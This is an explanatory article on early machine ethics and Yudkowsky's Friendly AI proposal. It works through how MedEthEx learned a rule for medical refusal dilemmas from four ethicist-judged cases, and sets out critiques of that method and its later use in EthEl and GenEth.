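# Teaching machines ethics by example: early machine ethics and the Friendly AI proposal compared

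## Two projects for teaching machines right from wrong

Machine ethics is an academic field that tries to make machines behave ethically toward people. It took shape under that name in the mid-2000s, when a few philosophers and computer scientists began writing programs that answered moral questions. Friendly AI is a slightly older idea from outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the term for an AI whose actions benefit humans and that may be far more capable than they are.

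Early machine ethics researchers and Yudkowsky, in his Friendly AI proposal, both thought that a human teacher could pass ethics on to a machine by judging particular situations for it. In machine ethics the teacher was usually a professional ethicist, and in Yudkowsky's proposal it was a programmer. But they had very different machines in mind.

### What each project wanted to build

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) described machine ethics, also called machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics, as an attempt to put moral decision-making faculties into computers and robots. It deals with what machines themselves do, whereas the older field of computer ethics deals with what people do with computers. Their examples came from technology already in use. Driverless trains ran at airports and on some metro lines, so they asked whether a train should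 take into account that five workers stood on one track and a child on the other. Allen had driven from Texas to California and had his credit card refused at a petrol pump, because a central computer had flagged a purchase so far from home as suspicious. They granted that this mattered little, but an automated medical system might one day refuse someone a life-saving operation.

They put off the question of whether a machine can really be moral, and saw the engineering task as getting machines to act "as if they were moral agents". The field usually calls such a machine an artificial moral agent, meaning one that takes moral considerations into account when choosing what to do.

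The machines that researchers built were narrow. MedEthEx, a program that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented in 2006, gave advice on one kind of medical dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and the care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program did well if its answers agreed with those of ethicists. The Andersons then designed EthEl, a system for the care of old people, which would remind a patient to take medicine and decide when a refusal was serious enough to report. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, expected this move from giving advice to acting. He thought that the early systems would only support human decisions, but that people would come to rely on them until the machines were in effect making the decisions.

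Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, started with very powerful AI. His definition of Friendly AI covered every AI able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including far more advanced ones, but he was most concerned with a seed AI, a proposed early AI that could repeatedly improve itself by understanding and rewriting its own design. He thought the likeliest outcome was a single seed AI that became superintelligent very quickly, and he wanted designers to plan for this happening in weeks or even hours. He compared the problem to building a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. He favored the engineer's caution because an AI that stays benevolent with enormous physical power could probably also run a city's traffic lights, but success with traffic lights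 would prove little about whether an AI would stay benevolent with that much power.

Given this starting point, designers could not rely on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed, since it might not stay that way, or on anyone being able to restrain it by force. They could not rely on their own competence either, because Yudkowsky regarded programmer error as nearly certain. He wrote that an ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

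The two projects defined success differently. A medical adviser that reproduced its ethicists' verdicts had done its job, but a seed AI that reproduced its programmers' verdicts, errors included, would have failed at what Yudkowsky cared about most. This difference follows from what each side expected of the technology. Allen and colleagues wrote that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate humanity, declined to make predictions about full-blown AI, and confined themselves to incremental steps from existing systems. MedEthEx was also a working program, while *Creating Friendly AI* was a design document for a machine that nobody yet knew how to build.

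### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) introduced the field's standard way of classifying its methods, which is by where a machine's ethics comes from. In a top-down design, the builders choose an ethical theory at the start and write it into the program. In a bottom-up design, they let the system acquire moral behaviour from cases or experience. A hybrid design combines the two.

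Jeremy, an early program by the Andersons and Armen, shows the top-down approach in its purest form. It takes its name from Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who held that the right action is the one with the best balance of pleasure over displeasure. For each possible action the program computes

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

with one term for each person affected, and then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose an action has an even chance of giving one person three days of strong pleasure (intensity 2) and is certain to give another person one day of mild displeasure (intensity −1). The total is 2 × 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 × 1, or 2. Nothing here comes from examples. The theory does all the work once a user has typed in the numbers.

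Wallach illustrated the bottom-up approach with Peter Danielson's computer simulations of evolution, in which researchers watched for social values emerging among artificial life forms, and with the possibility of giving a learning system something like a moral education. The builder of such a system may have only a vague idea of the goal, which Wallach described as an ideal to be discovered.

Both approaches have well-known weaknesses. A top-down system is predictable, but philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and the consequences of an action continue without limit, so no computer can add them all up. A bottom-up system needs no finished theory, but someone must label its examples consistently. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, describes how such a system may also learn the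 wrong rule from its examples or fail on cases unlike those it has seen.

MedEthEx is a hybrid by this standard. Its builders gave the program a short list of duties from an existing theory of medical ethics, which is the top-down part. The theory did not specify which duty should take priority when two conflict, so the program learned that from cases that ethicists had judged. Tolmeijer and colleagues class MedEthEx as a hybrid because it does this learning itself, and EthEl as top-down because it only applies a principle that another program has already learned. Wallach treated the duties of medical ethics as a top-down theory for one domain, which is consistent with the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues because he was describing the list of duties and they were classifying whole systems.

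The boundaries between these categories are loose, however. The survey also classifies as a hybrid the neural network that the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained on cases of killing and letting die. Yet Guarini gave the network no list of duties, and the survey's own example of a bottom-up method is training a neural network on labelled cases. Yudkowsky's proposal is even harder to classify. He wanted programmers to design the mechanisms that would make an AI want to learn what is good, and then let it learn most of the detail, partly by asking them questions. This resembles a hybrid, except that the part built in advance is mostly an architecture for learning and correcting mistakes, whereas a machine ethicist would have built in a theory of right action.

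Allen came to think that people are hybrids too. In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he described human moral agency as a mixture of top-down and bottom-up processes that often work at different speeds, as when someone acts quickly and thinks the matter over later. Wallach and Allen (2009) had already argued, in the chapter *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* of *Moral machines*, that one can describe a virtue such as honesty explicitly, while a person acquires it through practice. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) still used the division between top-down and bottom-up in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, but they redrew it as a continuum and found the popular techniques clustered at its two ends.

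### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Machines also differ in whether they contain any representation of ethics. The philosopher James Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, distinguished four kinds of machine on roughly these lines. At the lowest level are ethical-impact agents, whose use has moral consequences whatever their design, such as an assembly-line robot that takes over someone's job. Implicit ethical agents behave acceptably because their designers constrained them to be safe and reliable. Moor's examples were cash machines and aircraft autopilots. An autopilot keeps passengers alive, but nothing in its software represents harm or duty.

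An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons with them to reach a decision. MedEthEx is explicit within its one small domain because it consults a principle about duties. Moor's highest category, which so far includes only humans, is the full ethical agent, which can justify its judgments and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The Andersons wanted explicit agents because a patient or a doctor may well ask why a machine acted as it did, and a machine with a principle can cite it. They also hoped that a principle would carry over to situations the machine's builders had not foreseen. Preferring explicit agents leaves open how a machine should get its ethics. Moor allowed in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a later restatement for a general audience in *Philosophy Now*, that an explicit agent might acquire ethical knowledge from a hand-written program,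 a trained neural network or a simulation of evolution. Tolmeijer and colleagues found Moor's scheme useful for a first sorting but too coarse for comparing technologies, and complained that he never defined a moral agent. One can doubt, for instance, that an autopilot is an agent of any sort.

### Duties, principles and settled cases

The theory behind MedEthEx goes back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that morality consists of several duties, none of them absolute. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless a stronger one overrides it. For example, you ought to keep a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but if you come across a road accident on the way, your duty to help the injured overrides the promise. Allen and colleagues described an absolute duty in engineering terms as a hard constraint, which a program must never violate, and a prima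 facie duty as a soft constraint, which may give way to other goals.

Ross's list had seven duties. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress later drew up a shorter one for medicine, with four principles: respect the patient's autonomy, do no harm, promote the patient's welfare, and distribute care justly. Lists like these appeal to people who think that consequences, rights and justice all matter. But Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger when two of them conflict, which is a great drawback for a programmer. If a patient refuses a helpful drug, for example, respecting autonomy means accepting the refusal, while promoting the patient's welfare means trying again, and the list gives no way to choose.

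The Andersons and Armen tried to close the gap with arithmetic in W.D., a program they named after Ross. The user scores each action on how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and the program picks the action with the highest weighted sum. This method always produces a ranking, but someone has to choose the weights first, and Ross's theory does not supply them.

Moral philosophy offered two other methods that begin from judgments about cases. In one, which John Rawls outlined in 1951 and later named reflective equilibrium, you adjust your principles and your judgments about cases to each other until they agree. Someone who believes lying is always wrong, but is sure it is right to lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding, has to amend the principle or give up the judgment. The Andersons took this as their model for filling Ross's gap. Their program would draw a principle from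 cases on which ethicists had clear views, and they would test it on further cases and refine it. Rawls allowed both principles and judgments to change, but MedEthEx kept the ethicists' judgments fixed and changed only the principle.

Casuistry is reasoning from settled cases, with few or no general principles. For example, a hospital committee that has agreed that a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion will ask whether a patient who refuses a feeding tube is in the same position in every way that matters. Some machine ethicists built programs on this model, which look up similar past cases and leave the verdict to a person. The Andersons thought casuistry was not enough by itself, but they also relied on cases. They chose medicine because ethicists in that field had discussed so many actual cases that they had begun to agree on the answers.

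### The main works, 2000 to 2011

- 2000: Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser publish *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, which Wallach credits with coining the phrase "artificial moral agents".
- 2001: Yudkowsky releases *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* on 15 June.
- 2003: Bruce McLaren describes SIROCCO, a program that retrieves past cases and professional rules relevant to a new problem in engineering ethics.
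- 2004: The Andersons and Armen present Jeremy and W.D.
- 2005: The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence holds a symposium on machine ethics, and Allen, Smit and Wallach publish their three-way division.
- 2006: The magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* devotes a special issue to machine ethics, with articles by Moor and Guarini among others. MedEthEx appears the same year.
- 2008: The Andersons describe EthEl.
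- 2009: Wallach and Allen publish *Moral Machines*, a book-length treatment of artificial moral agents.
- 2011: The Andersons bring out the collected volume *Machine Ethics*, which grew out of the 2005 symposium.

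## How MedEthEx learned a rule from four medical cases

Before MedEthEx, the Andersons and Armen wrote two simpler programs, Jeremy and W.D., and their objections to each one shaped the next. They began with utilitarianism because it treats ethics as a matter of calculation. Anderson and Anderson (2011) recalled in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* that this made it ideally suited to showing that a program could compute an answer to a moral dilemma.

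Jeremy's full formula multiplies the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, described a version that needs less input from the user and leaves out duration. For each person affected, the user chooses one of five grades of pleasure or displeasure, worth 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, and one of three likelihoods, worth 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. If an action is somewhat likely to please one person very much, and very likely to displease another person somewhat, its total is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8, or 0.2. It therefore ranks slightly above an action that affects nobody, which scores 0.

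The team thought a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person can, since it calculates strictly, favours nobody and can consider every available action. They objected to the theory itself because it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They did keep one idea from it, combining the intensity and duration of an action's effects and the number of people affected into a single level when they later graded how far the action satisfies a duty.

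W.D.'s weighted sum covers Ross's seven duties: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and developing one's own talents. Accounts differ on where the weights came from. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, wrote that the team trained the program on scored test cases and calibrated it against expert judgment. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes W.D. as using inductive logic programming (ILP), the learning method of MedEthEx. The survey is probably mistaken, because Anderson and colleagues gave the weakness of linear weights as a reason for turning to ILP. If Goodall is right, W.D. already learned from a teacher but could learn only a set of weights.

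### The dilemma and its scales

Anderson and colleagues thought an ethical theory should be consistent, never calling the same action both right and wrong in the same circumstances. It should also cover every dilemma, be practical to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought Ross's list of duties could fail all four tests because it had no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties, so anyone could justify almost anything by declaring the duty behind it the most important. MedEthEx was their attempt to supply one for a single small problem, whether to accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

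Three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles are relevant to the choice, and each action gets a whole-number score from −2 to +2 on each principle.

| Value | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | The action will probably prevent severe harm to the patient | It will probably improve the patient's quality of life a lot | The worker does as the patient wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
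| +1 | It will probably prevent some harm | It will probably improve quality of life somewhat | The worker does as the patient wishes but doubts that the decision is fully autonomous |
| 0 | It will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action will probably improve quality of life | Does not occur |
| −1 | It will probably cause some harm that the worker could have prevented | The other action would probably have improved quality of life somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
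| −2 | It will probably cause severe harm that the worker could have prevented | The other action would probably have improved quality of life a lot | Does not occur |

Two of the autonomy values do not occur because the dilemma always involves autonomy and nobody proposes to force the treatment on the patient. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands his condition and what will probably happen without treatment. He must also be reasonably free of outside constraints, such as pressure from other people or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that will probably change over time.

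On these scales, the two actions get opposite scores for both harm and beneficence. For example, if trying again would prevent severe harm (+2), then accepting the refusal lets that harm happen (−2). The harm at stake can be none, some or severe, the benefit can be none, some or large, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

### Four cases and their mirror images

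The team looked for dilemmas in which the duties pull against each other and ethicists agree on the answer. More recent researchers have given the first half of that check to software. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes moral dilemmas that a language model extracted from four classical works. A logic solver then confirmed that each of the two duties in a dilemma was achievable alone and that the two were not achievable together, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. Anderson and colleagues did this by hand, and they needed only four of their 18 cases for training. (Their conference paper on MedEthEx from the same year used five.)

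In case 1, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. His long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The right answer is to accept his refusal, because his decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

In case 2, a patient has a virus that must run its course. A drug could ease some of his symptoms, but he refuses it because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, but the doctor should still accept it because so little is at stake.

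The patient in case 3 has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again to persuade him to accept the treatment.

The patient in case 4 has a very large noncancerous growth on his face, which has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. The doctor believes this resignation comes from depression and the operation could vastly improve his life, so here too the doctor should try again to change his mind.

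In the table below, each triple gives the values for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the duty differentials, which are the better action's values minus the worse action's. The learner uses only these differentials.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Right answer | Duty differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic, religious refusal | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
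| 2. Symptom relief, false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy, denial | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Facial surgery, depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

Learning also requires examples of wrong answers, which the team made by swapping the two actions in each positive example. If accepting is better than trying again in case 1, then trying again is not better than accepting. The swap reverses every sign, so the four negative examples are (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2).

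### How the program found its rule

ILP is a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In MedEthEx the rules define a relation, supersedes(Action1, Action2), which is true when Action1 is ethically preferable to Action2. Each rule, or clause, sets a minimum for each of the three differentials. Action1 supersedes Action2 if the differentials meet all the minimums in any one clause.

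The search starts from the most general rule possible, under which every action supersedes every other. That rule covers the four positives but also the four negatives, so the program adds clauses and tightens them until the rule covers none of the negatives. The program ended with four clauses, one for each training case. The table marks a minimum of −4 as "any" because no differential can be lower.

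| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Built around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 | case 1 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 | case 2 |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 | case 3 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 | case 4 |

These numbers come from the negative examples. Case 1 has an autonomy differential of 3, and no negative has one above 2, so a single condition on autonomy excludes them all. Case 3 needs two conditions. Requiring at least 1 on nonmaleficence removes the three negatives that have 0 or less there, and requiring at least −2 on autonomy removes the remaining one, (4, 4, −3). Clause 4 works the same way, with beneficence in place of nonmaleficence. Negatives lie close to Case 2 in several directions, so its clause has to restrict all three duties. In every clause, each real restriction is exactly one step above a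 value found in a negative example, so the rules are as loose as the negatives allow.

Common sense supports part of what a clause covers, since an action that does at least as well on every duty as a known right answer should also be right. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that the rest is somewhat speculative. The program assumes that a clause can safely cover cases near a positive example until somebody finds a negative example among them, and then it revises the clause.

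To apply the rule to a new case, the program subtracts one action's values from the other's and looks for a clause that fits the differences. Suppose a frightened patient refuses a treatment that would prevent severe harm and improve his life somewhat. Trying again scores (2, 1, −1) and accepting scores (−2, −1, 1), so the differentials for trying again are (4, 2, −2). Clause 3 fits these, so the program advises trying again. No clause fits the differentials for accepting, (−4, −2, 2).

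In this dilemma, the four clauses together mean that the health-care worker should challenge the patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Challenging the decision always scores lower on autonomy than accepting it, by 3 if the decision is fully autonomous and by 2 if it is not. No clause allows a deficit of 3, so the worker never challenges a fully autonomous decision. Clauses 3 and 4 allow a deficit of 2, but only if the challenge prevents some harm or brings a large benefit.

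### How much the four examples settled

All nine cases with a fully autonomous decision come out as "accept". The other nine look like this:

| Decision not fully autonomous | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm at stake | Accept | Accept (case 2) | Try again (case 4) |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again (case 3) | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

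The principle therefore gives "try again" as the answer in 7 of the 18 cases and "accept" in the other 11. The project's sources of ethical judgment agreed with its answers in all 14 cases not used in training, and the team took this as support for the method.

Most of the fourteen correct answers follow from the four examples by common sense alone, so they are less impressive as generalization than they sound. Case 1 is the hardest case for accepting a fully autonomous refusal, since both the harm and the benefit at stake are at their maximum. If accepting is right there, it is also right in the eight easier cases. Case 2 likewise settles the case where nothing is at stake, and case 3 settles the three cases with at least as much harm and at least as much benefit. That accounts for 12 of the 14, leaving open only the two cases in the left-hand column where the treatment would prevent harm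 and bring no other benefit.

The program answered "try again" in both, and its answer here was a guess. A different rule, which treats harm and benefit alike, fits the four training cases equally well. It counts some harm or some benefit as one point and severe harm or a large benefit as two, and it requires trying again whenever the decision is not fully autonomous and the points total at least two. It agrees with MedEthEx in 17 of the 18 cases and differs only where some harm but no benefit is at stake, as when a patient refuses protection against a mild illness because of a false rumour.

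This one case matters because the team wrote that the learned principle supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence. The principle does weigh them that way, since any harm is enough to justify trying again, while a benefit must be large. But the four examples did not require this. It came from the program's preference for clauses that restrict as few duties as possible, which left beneficence out of clause 3. The ethicists' judgment about a single unseen case then confirmed the program's guess. The support for Ross comes from that judgment, which the team could have obtained by asking the ethicists.

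The principle is still useful as a summary. The Andersons believed nobody had stated it explicitly before, and it is short enough for a doctor to remember and dispute. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that AI "makes Philosophy honest". The published clauses are a fair example of his point, since anyone can check them by hand against cases their makers did not consider.

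### Why fixed weights were not enough

Anderson and colleagues wrote that linear weights cannot capture how the duties relate. Their four training cases are enough to prove this. Let n, b and a be the weights on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and suppose the program picks the action with the higher weighted sum, as W.D. did.

In case 3, trying again must be the better choice, so 2n + 2b − 2a must be greater than zero, which means n + b > a. In case 1, it must be the worse choice, so 4n + 4b < 3a, which means n + b < ¾a. Both can hold only if a is smaller than three quarters of itself, which is true only when a is negative. But if a were negative, respecting the patient's wishes would count as a fault, which would be absurd.

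Cases 2 and 4 rule out a negative a anyway. Accepting must score higher in case 2, so b < a. Trying again must score higher in case 4, so 4b > 2a, which means b > ½a. Together these give a > ½a, so a must be positive. Since a can't be both negative and positive, no set of weights gives the right answer in all four cases.

The problem is that no opposing consideration can outweigh a fully autonomous decision in these judgments, yet the scale puts only one point between a fully autonomous decision and a doubtful one. A weight large enough to make that point decisive in case 1 would also make autonomy outweigh the opposing considerations in case 3.

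The proof is narrower than the team's wording suggests, however. It applies to weighted sums with nothing added. Let N, B and A be the differentials for trying again, and let the program recommend trying again whenever

2N + B + 10A + 17 > 0.

For the training cases in order, the left-hand side equals −1, −1, 3 and 1, which gives the right answer each time, and the formula also matches MedEthEx on the other 14. The added 17 is a constant bonus for trying again, so using the formula requires identifying which action is "try again", whereas the learned clauses depend only on duties and can in principle compare any two actions. Alternatively, if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would reproduce all 18 answers without the added 17.

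The 18 cases did not strictly need ILP, but Anderson and colleagues had other reasons for choosing it. They did not know in advance what sort of relation holds between duties. For instance, they did not know whether it is transitive, meaning that an action that beats a second one also beats everything the second one beats. Using weights means assuming that the relation is transitive. A logical rule is also easy to read and check for consistency, and it lets builders add background knowledge about the duties.

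### Where the moral judgment comes in

The correct answers came from a discussion of similar cases in *Deciding for Others*, a book on medical decisions by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The team wrote that the ethicist's views reflected a general consensus, but reported no survey of ethicists to establish this. The same sources supplied the answers for the 14 unseen cases, so the program's agreement with those answers shows that it correctly extended the views it was trained on, but gives no independent reason to think those views are right.

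Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, objected to relying on intuitions at all. They cited experiments in which irrelevant features of a situation change people's moral judgments, and argued that professional ethicists do no better than other people. The Andersons had defended learning from ethicists by arguing that thinking long and deeply about ethics produces real expertise. Hooker and Kim's evidence against this is thin because, as they conceded in a footnote, the review they cited examines whether ethicists act consistently with their beliefs and does not directly test their intuitions.

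They also objected that the method doesn't work where ethicists disagree. Anderson and colleagues accepted this limit. It was one reason they built an adviser first, since an adviser can pass a hard decision back to its user. But Hooker and Kim replied that a machine acting on its own may not have that option, because not choosing is itself a choice.

Even where ethicists agree, someone has to describe the patient's case in six numbers before MedEthEx can process it. The user answers a series of questions about each duty, and the program's interface converts the answers into a level for that duty. The questions draw on ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma and make the coding more uniform, but the user still has to decide, for example, whether a patient's fear is irrational.

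A single scoring decision of this kind can reverse the advice. In case 4, the doctor thinks the patient's resignation comes from depression. Another doctor might think the patient has considered his life and made his peace with it, and would score acceptance +2 on autonomy instead of +1. Clause 1 would then apply, and MedEthEx would recommend accepting the refusal. The two doctors disagree about the only morally difficult question in the case, and the program does not help settle it.

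Case 3 is more troubling because the result depends on the team's own coding. The patient who refuses chemotherapy stands to lose a few months of life. Anderson and colleagues counted this both as some harm, because he will die sooner, and as a lost benefit, because he misses the chance of a somewhat longer life. Both describe the same months. If the team had counted them only as a lost benefit, trying again would have scored (0, 1, −1) and accepting (0, −1, 1). Case 2 has exactly the same scores but the opposite right answer, so no rule could have covered both cases.

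Most people would agree that a few months of life matter more than relief from the symptoms of a virus, and the team's verdicts on the two cases are reasonable. But the cases have different scores only because the team counted one loss as a harm and the other as a lost benefit. That choice matters a great deal under the learned principle, which treats any harm as sufficient but a modest loss of benefit as insufficient.

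### Outside the training dilemma

The learned clauses mention only duties, so a builder could apply them to other choices. The MedEthEx team planned to see whether the principle worked in other dilemmas involving the same three duties.

Three differentials that each run from −4 to 4 give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible combinations. The 18 cases and their mirror images occupy 36 of these. Applying the published clauses to the rest shows that each action supersedes the other in 151 of the 729 combinations, about a fifth.

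Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatments that the patient would accept equally willingly. One is slightly safer, and the other would do much more for the patient's quality of life. The differentials for the safer treatment are 1 on nonmaleficence, −3 on beneficence and 0 on autonomy. Clause 3 requires at least 1 on nonmaleficence and no worse than −2 on autonomy, so the safer treatment is preferable. The differentials for the more beneficial treatment are −1, 3 and 0. Clause 4 requires at least 3 on beneficence and no worse than −2 on autonomy, so that treatment is preferable too. A program that stopped at the first clause that was satisfied would recommend whichever treatment it tested first.

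The same thing happens when the two actions are equal on every duty. Clause 2 allows small deficits on all three, so each action counts as better than the other. A builder could treat that result as a tie, but not the conflict between the two treatments, because they do differ and the clauses rank them in opposite orders.

This breaks the team's own requirement that a theory never call an action both right and wrong. ILP guarantees consistency only in a weaker sense, which is that the rules cover none of the negative examples supplied. The swapped cases stopped "better than" from running both ways, but only in those cases. The program was not given a general rule that this holds for every pair of actions, although Anderson and colleagues said ILP handles such background knowledge well. In their defence, the contradictions all lie outside the dilemma that MedEthEx was for. Their method also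 allows for repair, but the program would not detect the problem until an ethicist judged the two treatments. That judgement would supply a new negative example and force the program to tighten a clause.

Clause 1 has a different problem, which a consistency check would not find. Under clause 1, an action that leads by 3 or more on autonomy is preferable whatever the harm. The clause came from the case of a man whose refusal endangered only himself, and the team justified the verdict by saying that a patient should control what happens to his own body. The scales count only harm to the patient, so if the same man had a dangerous infectious disease, they would leave out the danger to his family, and MedEthEx would still advise the doctor not to try again. Widening the scales to include harm to other people would not change the advice, because clause 1 ignores all harm.

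Hooker and Kim raised the opposite objection to the treatment of autonomy. They imagined a company that gives false testimony to send a wrongly accused manager to prison, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If ten thousand people gain, they argued, the system has to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it, though −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This criticism does not apply to MedEthEx, whose clauses do not add duties together, though it would be fair against W.D., which does add them. If testifying scores −2 on autonomy and refusing to testify scores +2, refusing leads by 4 and is preferable under clause 1, however many shareholders there are. Testifying is not preferable under any clause, because it trails by 4 and no clause allows a deficit of more than 2. Hooker and Kim were more convincing when they said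 that the system has no adequate notion of autonomy, because MedEthEx receives autonomy as a number, and whoever supplies the number must already know what respecting a person requires.

The Andersons later used the learned principle in EthEl, their system for the care of old people, and built GenEth, a more general program for learning such principles. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes an agent whose principle, like MedEthEx's, consists of minimum differentials learned by ILP. The agent uses the principle to sort all its possible actions from best to worst. Sorting works only if no two actions each supersede the other, so the principle has to be consistent across every pair of actions the agent may need to compare.

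## Using the learned principles and testing them against ethicists

MedEthEx only gave advice, but EthEl, the Andersons' elder-care system, acted on the principle it had learned. If a patient ignored a reminder or refused medicine, EthEl decided whether to notify an overseer, usually a doctor.

The Andersons reused the principle from MedEthEx because the new dilemma involved the same three duties. They treated notifying the overseer as the counterpart of trying again to change the patient's mind, since both mean persisting against the patient's apparent wishes in order to prevent harm or preserve a benefit. The match is imperfect because the robot tells someone else about the patient, whereas the doctor talks to the patient, and none of the three duties covers privacy.

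### Timing a reminder

For each medicine, the overseer enters the time it is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable) and the number of hours before that harm would occur. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit expected from the medicine and the number of hours before the patient would lose that benefit. EthEl uses these inputs to calculate the duty levels, which rise over time for reminding and fall for not reminding. It issues a reminder once the principle makes reminding preferable. If the patient ignores the reminder, EthEl makes the same comparison between notifying and not notifying.

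*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a 2015 paper by Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock, follows a patient called Edith through this process. At time t1 she is an hour late with her medicine and nothing is yet at stake. Each action gets scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. Reminding her gets (0, 0, −1) and not reminding her gets (0, 0, 2). The scores for reminding her are (1, 1, −1) by t4 and (2, 2, −1) by t6. Lucas and Comstock add up each action's scores. At t1 the totals are −1 for reminding and 2 for not reminding, so EthEl stays silent. By t6 the total for reminding has reached 3, and EthEl reminds Edith.

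But the Andersons' procedure doesn't add scores. It checks the differentials against the learned clauses, and there the 2 for autonomy causes trouble. Reminding would always trail by 3 on autonomy, which the clauses from MedEthEx treat as decisive because there it means that the patient's decision is fully autonomous. EthEl would never remind anyone of anything. Since the Andersons designed it to issue reminders, they presumably used the lower score of 1, which MedEthEx gives for going along with a decision that may not be fully autonomous. That makes sense for a patient who has simply forgotten. With that change, the timeline looks like this:

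| Time | Remind | Do not remind | Differentials for reminding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | Stay silent |
| t4 | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | +2, +2, −2 | Remind |
| t6 | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +1 | +4, +4, −2 | Remind |

The differentials at t4 are the same as those in the training case of the cancer patient in denial, so EthEl reminds Edith for the same formal reason that a doctor should try again with that patient.

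EthEl's five inputs all describe the medicine, not the patient's reasons for refusing it. MedEthEx asked its user whether the patient understood the situation and was free of pressure. A system that works only from EthEl's inputs needs a built-in assumption about this. It can treat every refusal as doubtful and report both confused patients and those who have thought carefully and decided to stop a treatment, or it can treat every refusal as fully autonomous and report neither.

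The Andersons later programmed an ethical principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Anderson and Anderson (2010) presented it in *Scientific American* as the first robot to have one. According to Moral Machines' *machine ethics in scientific american* (2010), Nao could find a patient who was due a reminder, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient and e-mail the overseer if necessary.

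### Letting the ethicist choose the duties

In MedEthEx and EthEl, programmers fixed the list of duties and the scales before the learning began. Anderson and Anderson proposed in 2011 that a program should learn these too, through dialogue with an ethicist. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) described a program that works this way.

GenEth begins with a type of dilemma and two possible actions, but no duties. The ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features, scores how far each is present or absent in each action, and says which action is right. The program then infers a duty to maximize any feature that is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, and a duty to minimize any feature that is absent from the right action or present in the wrong one. From there the learning works much as it did in MedEthEx.

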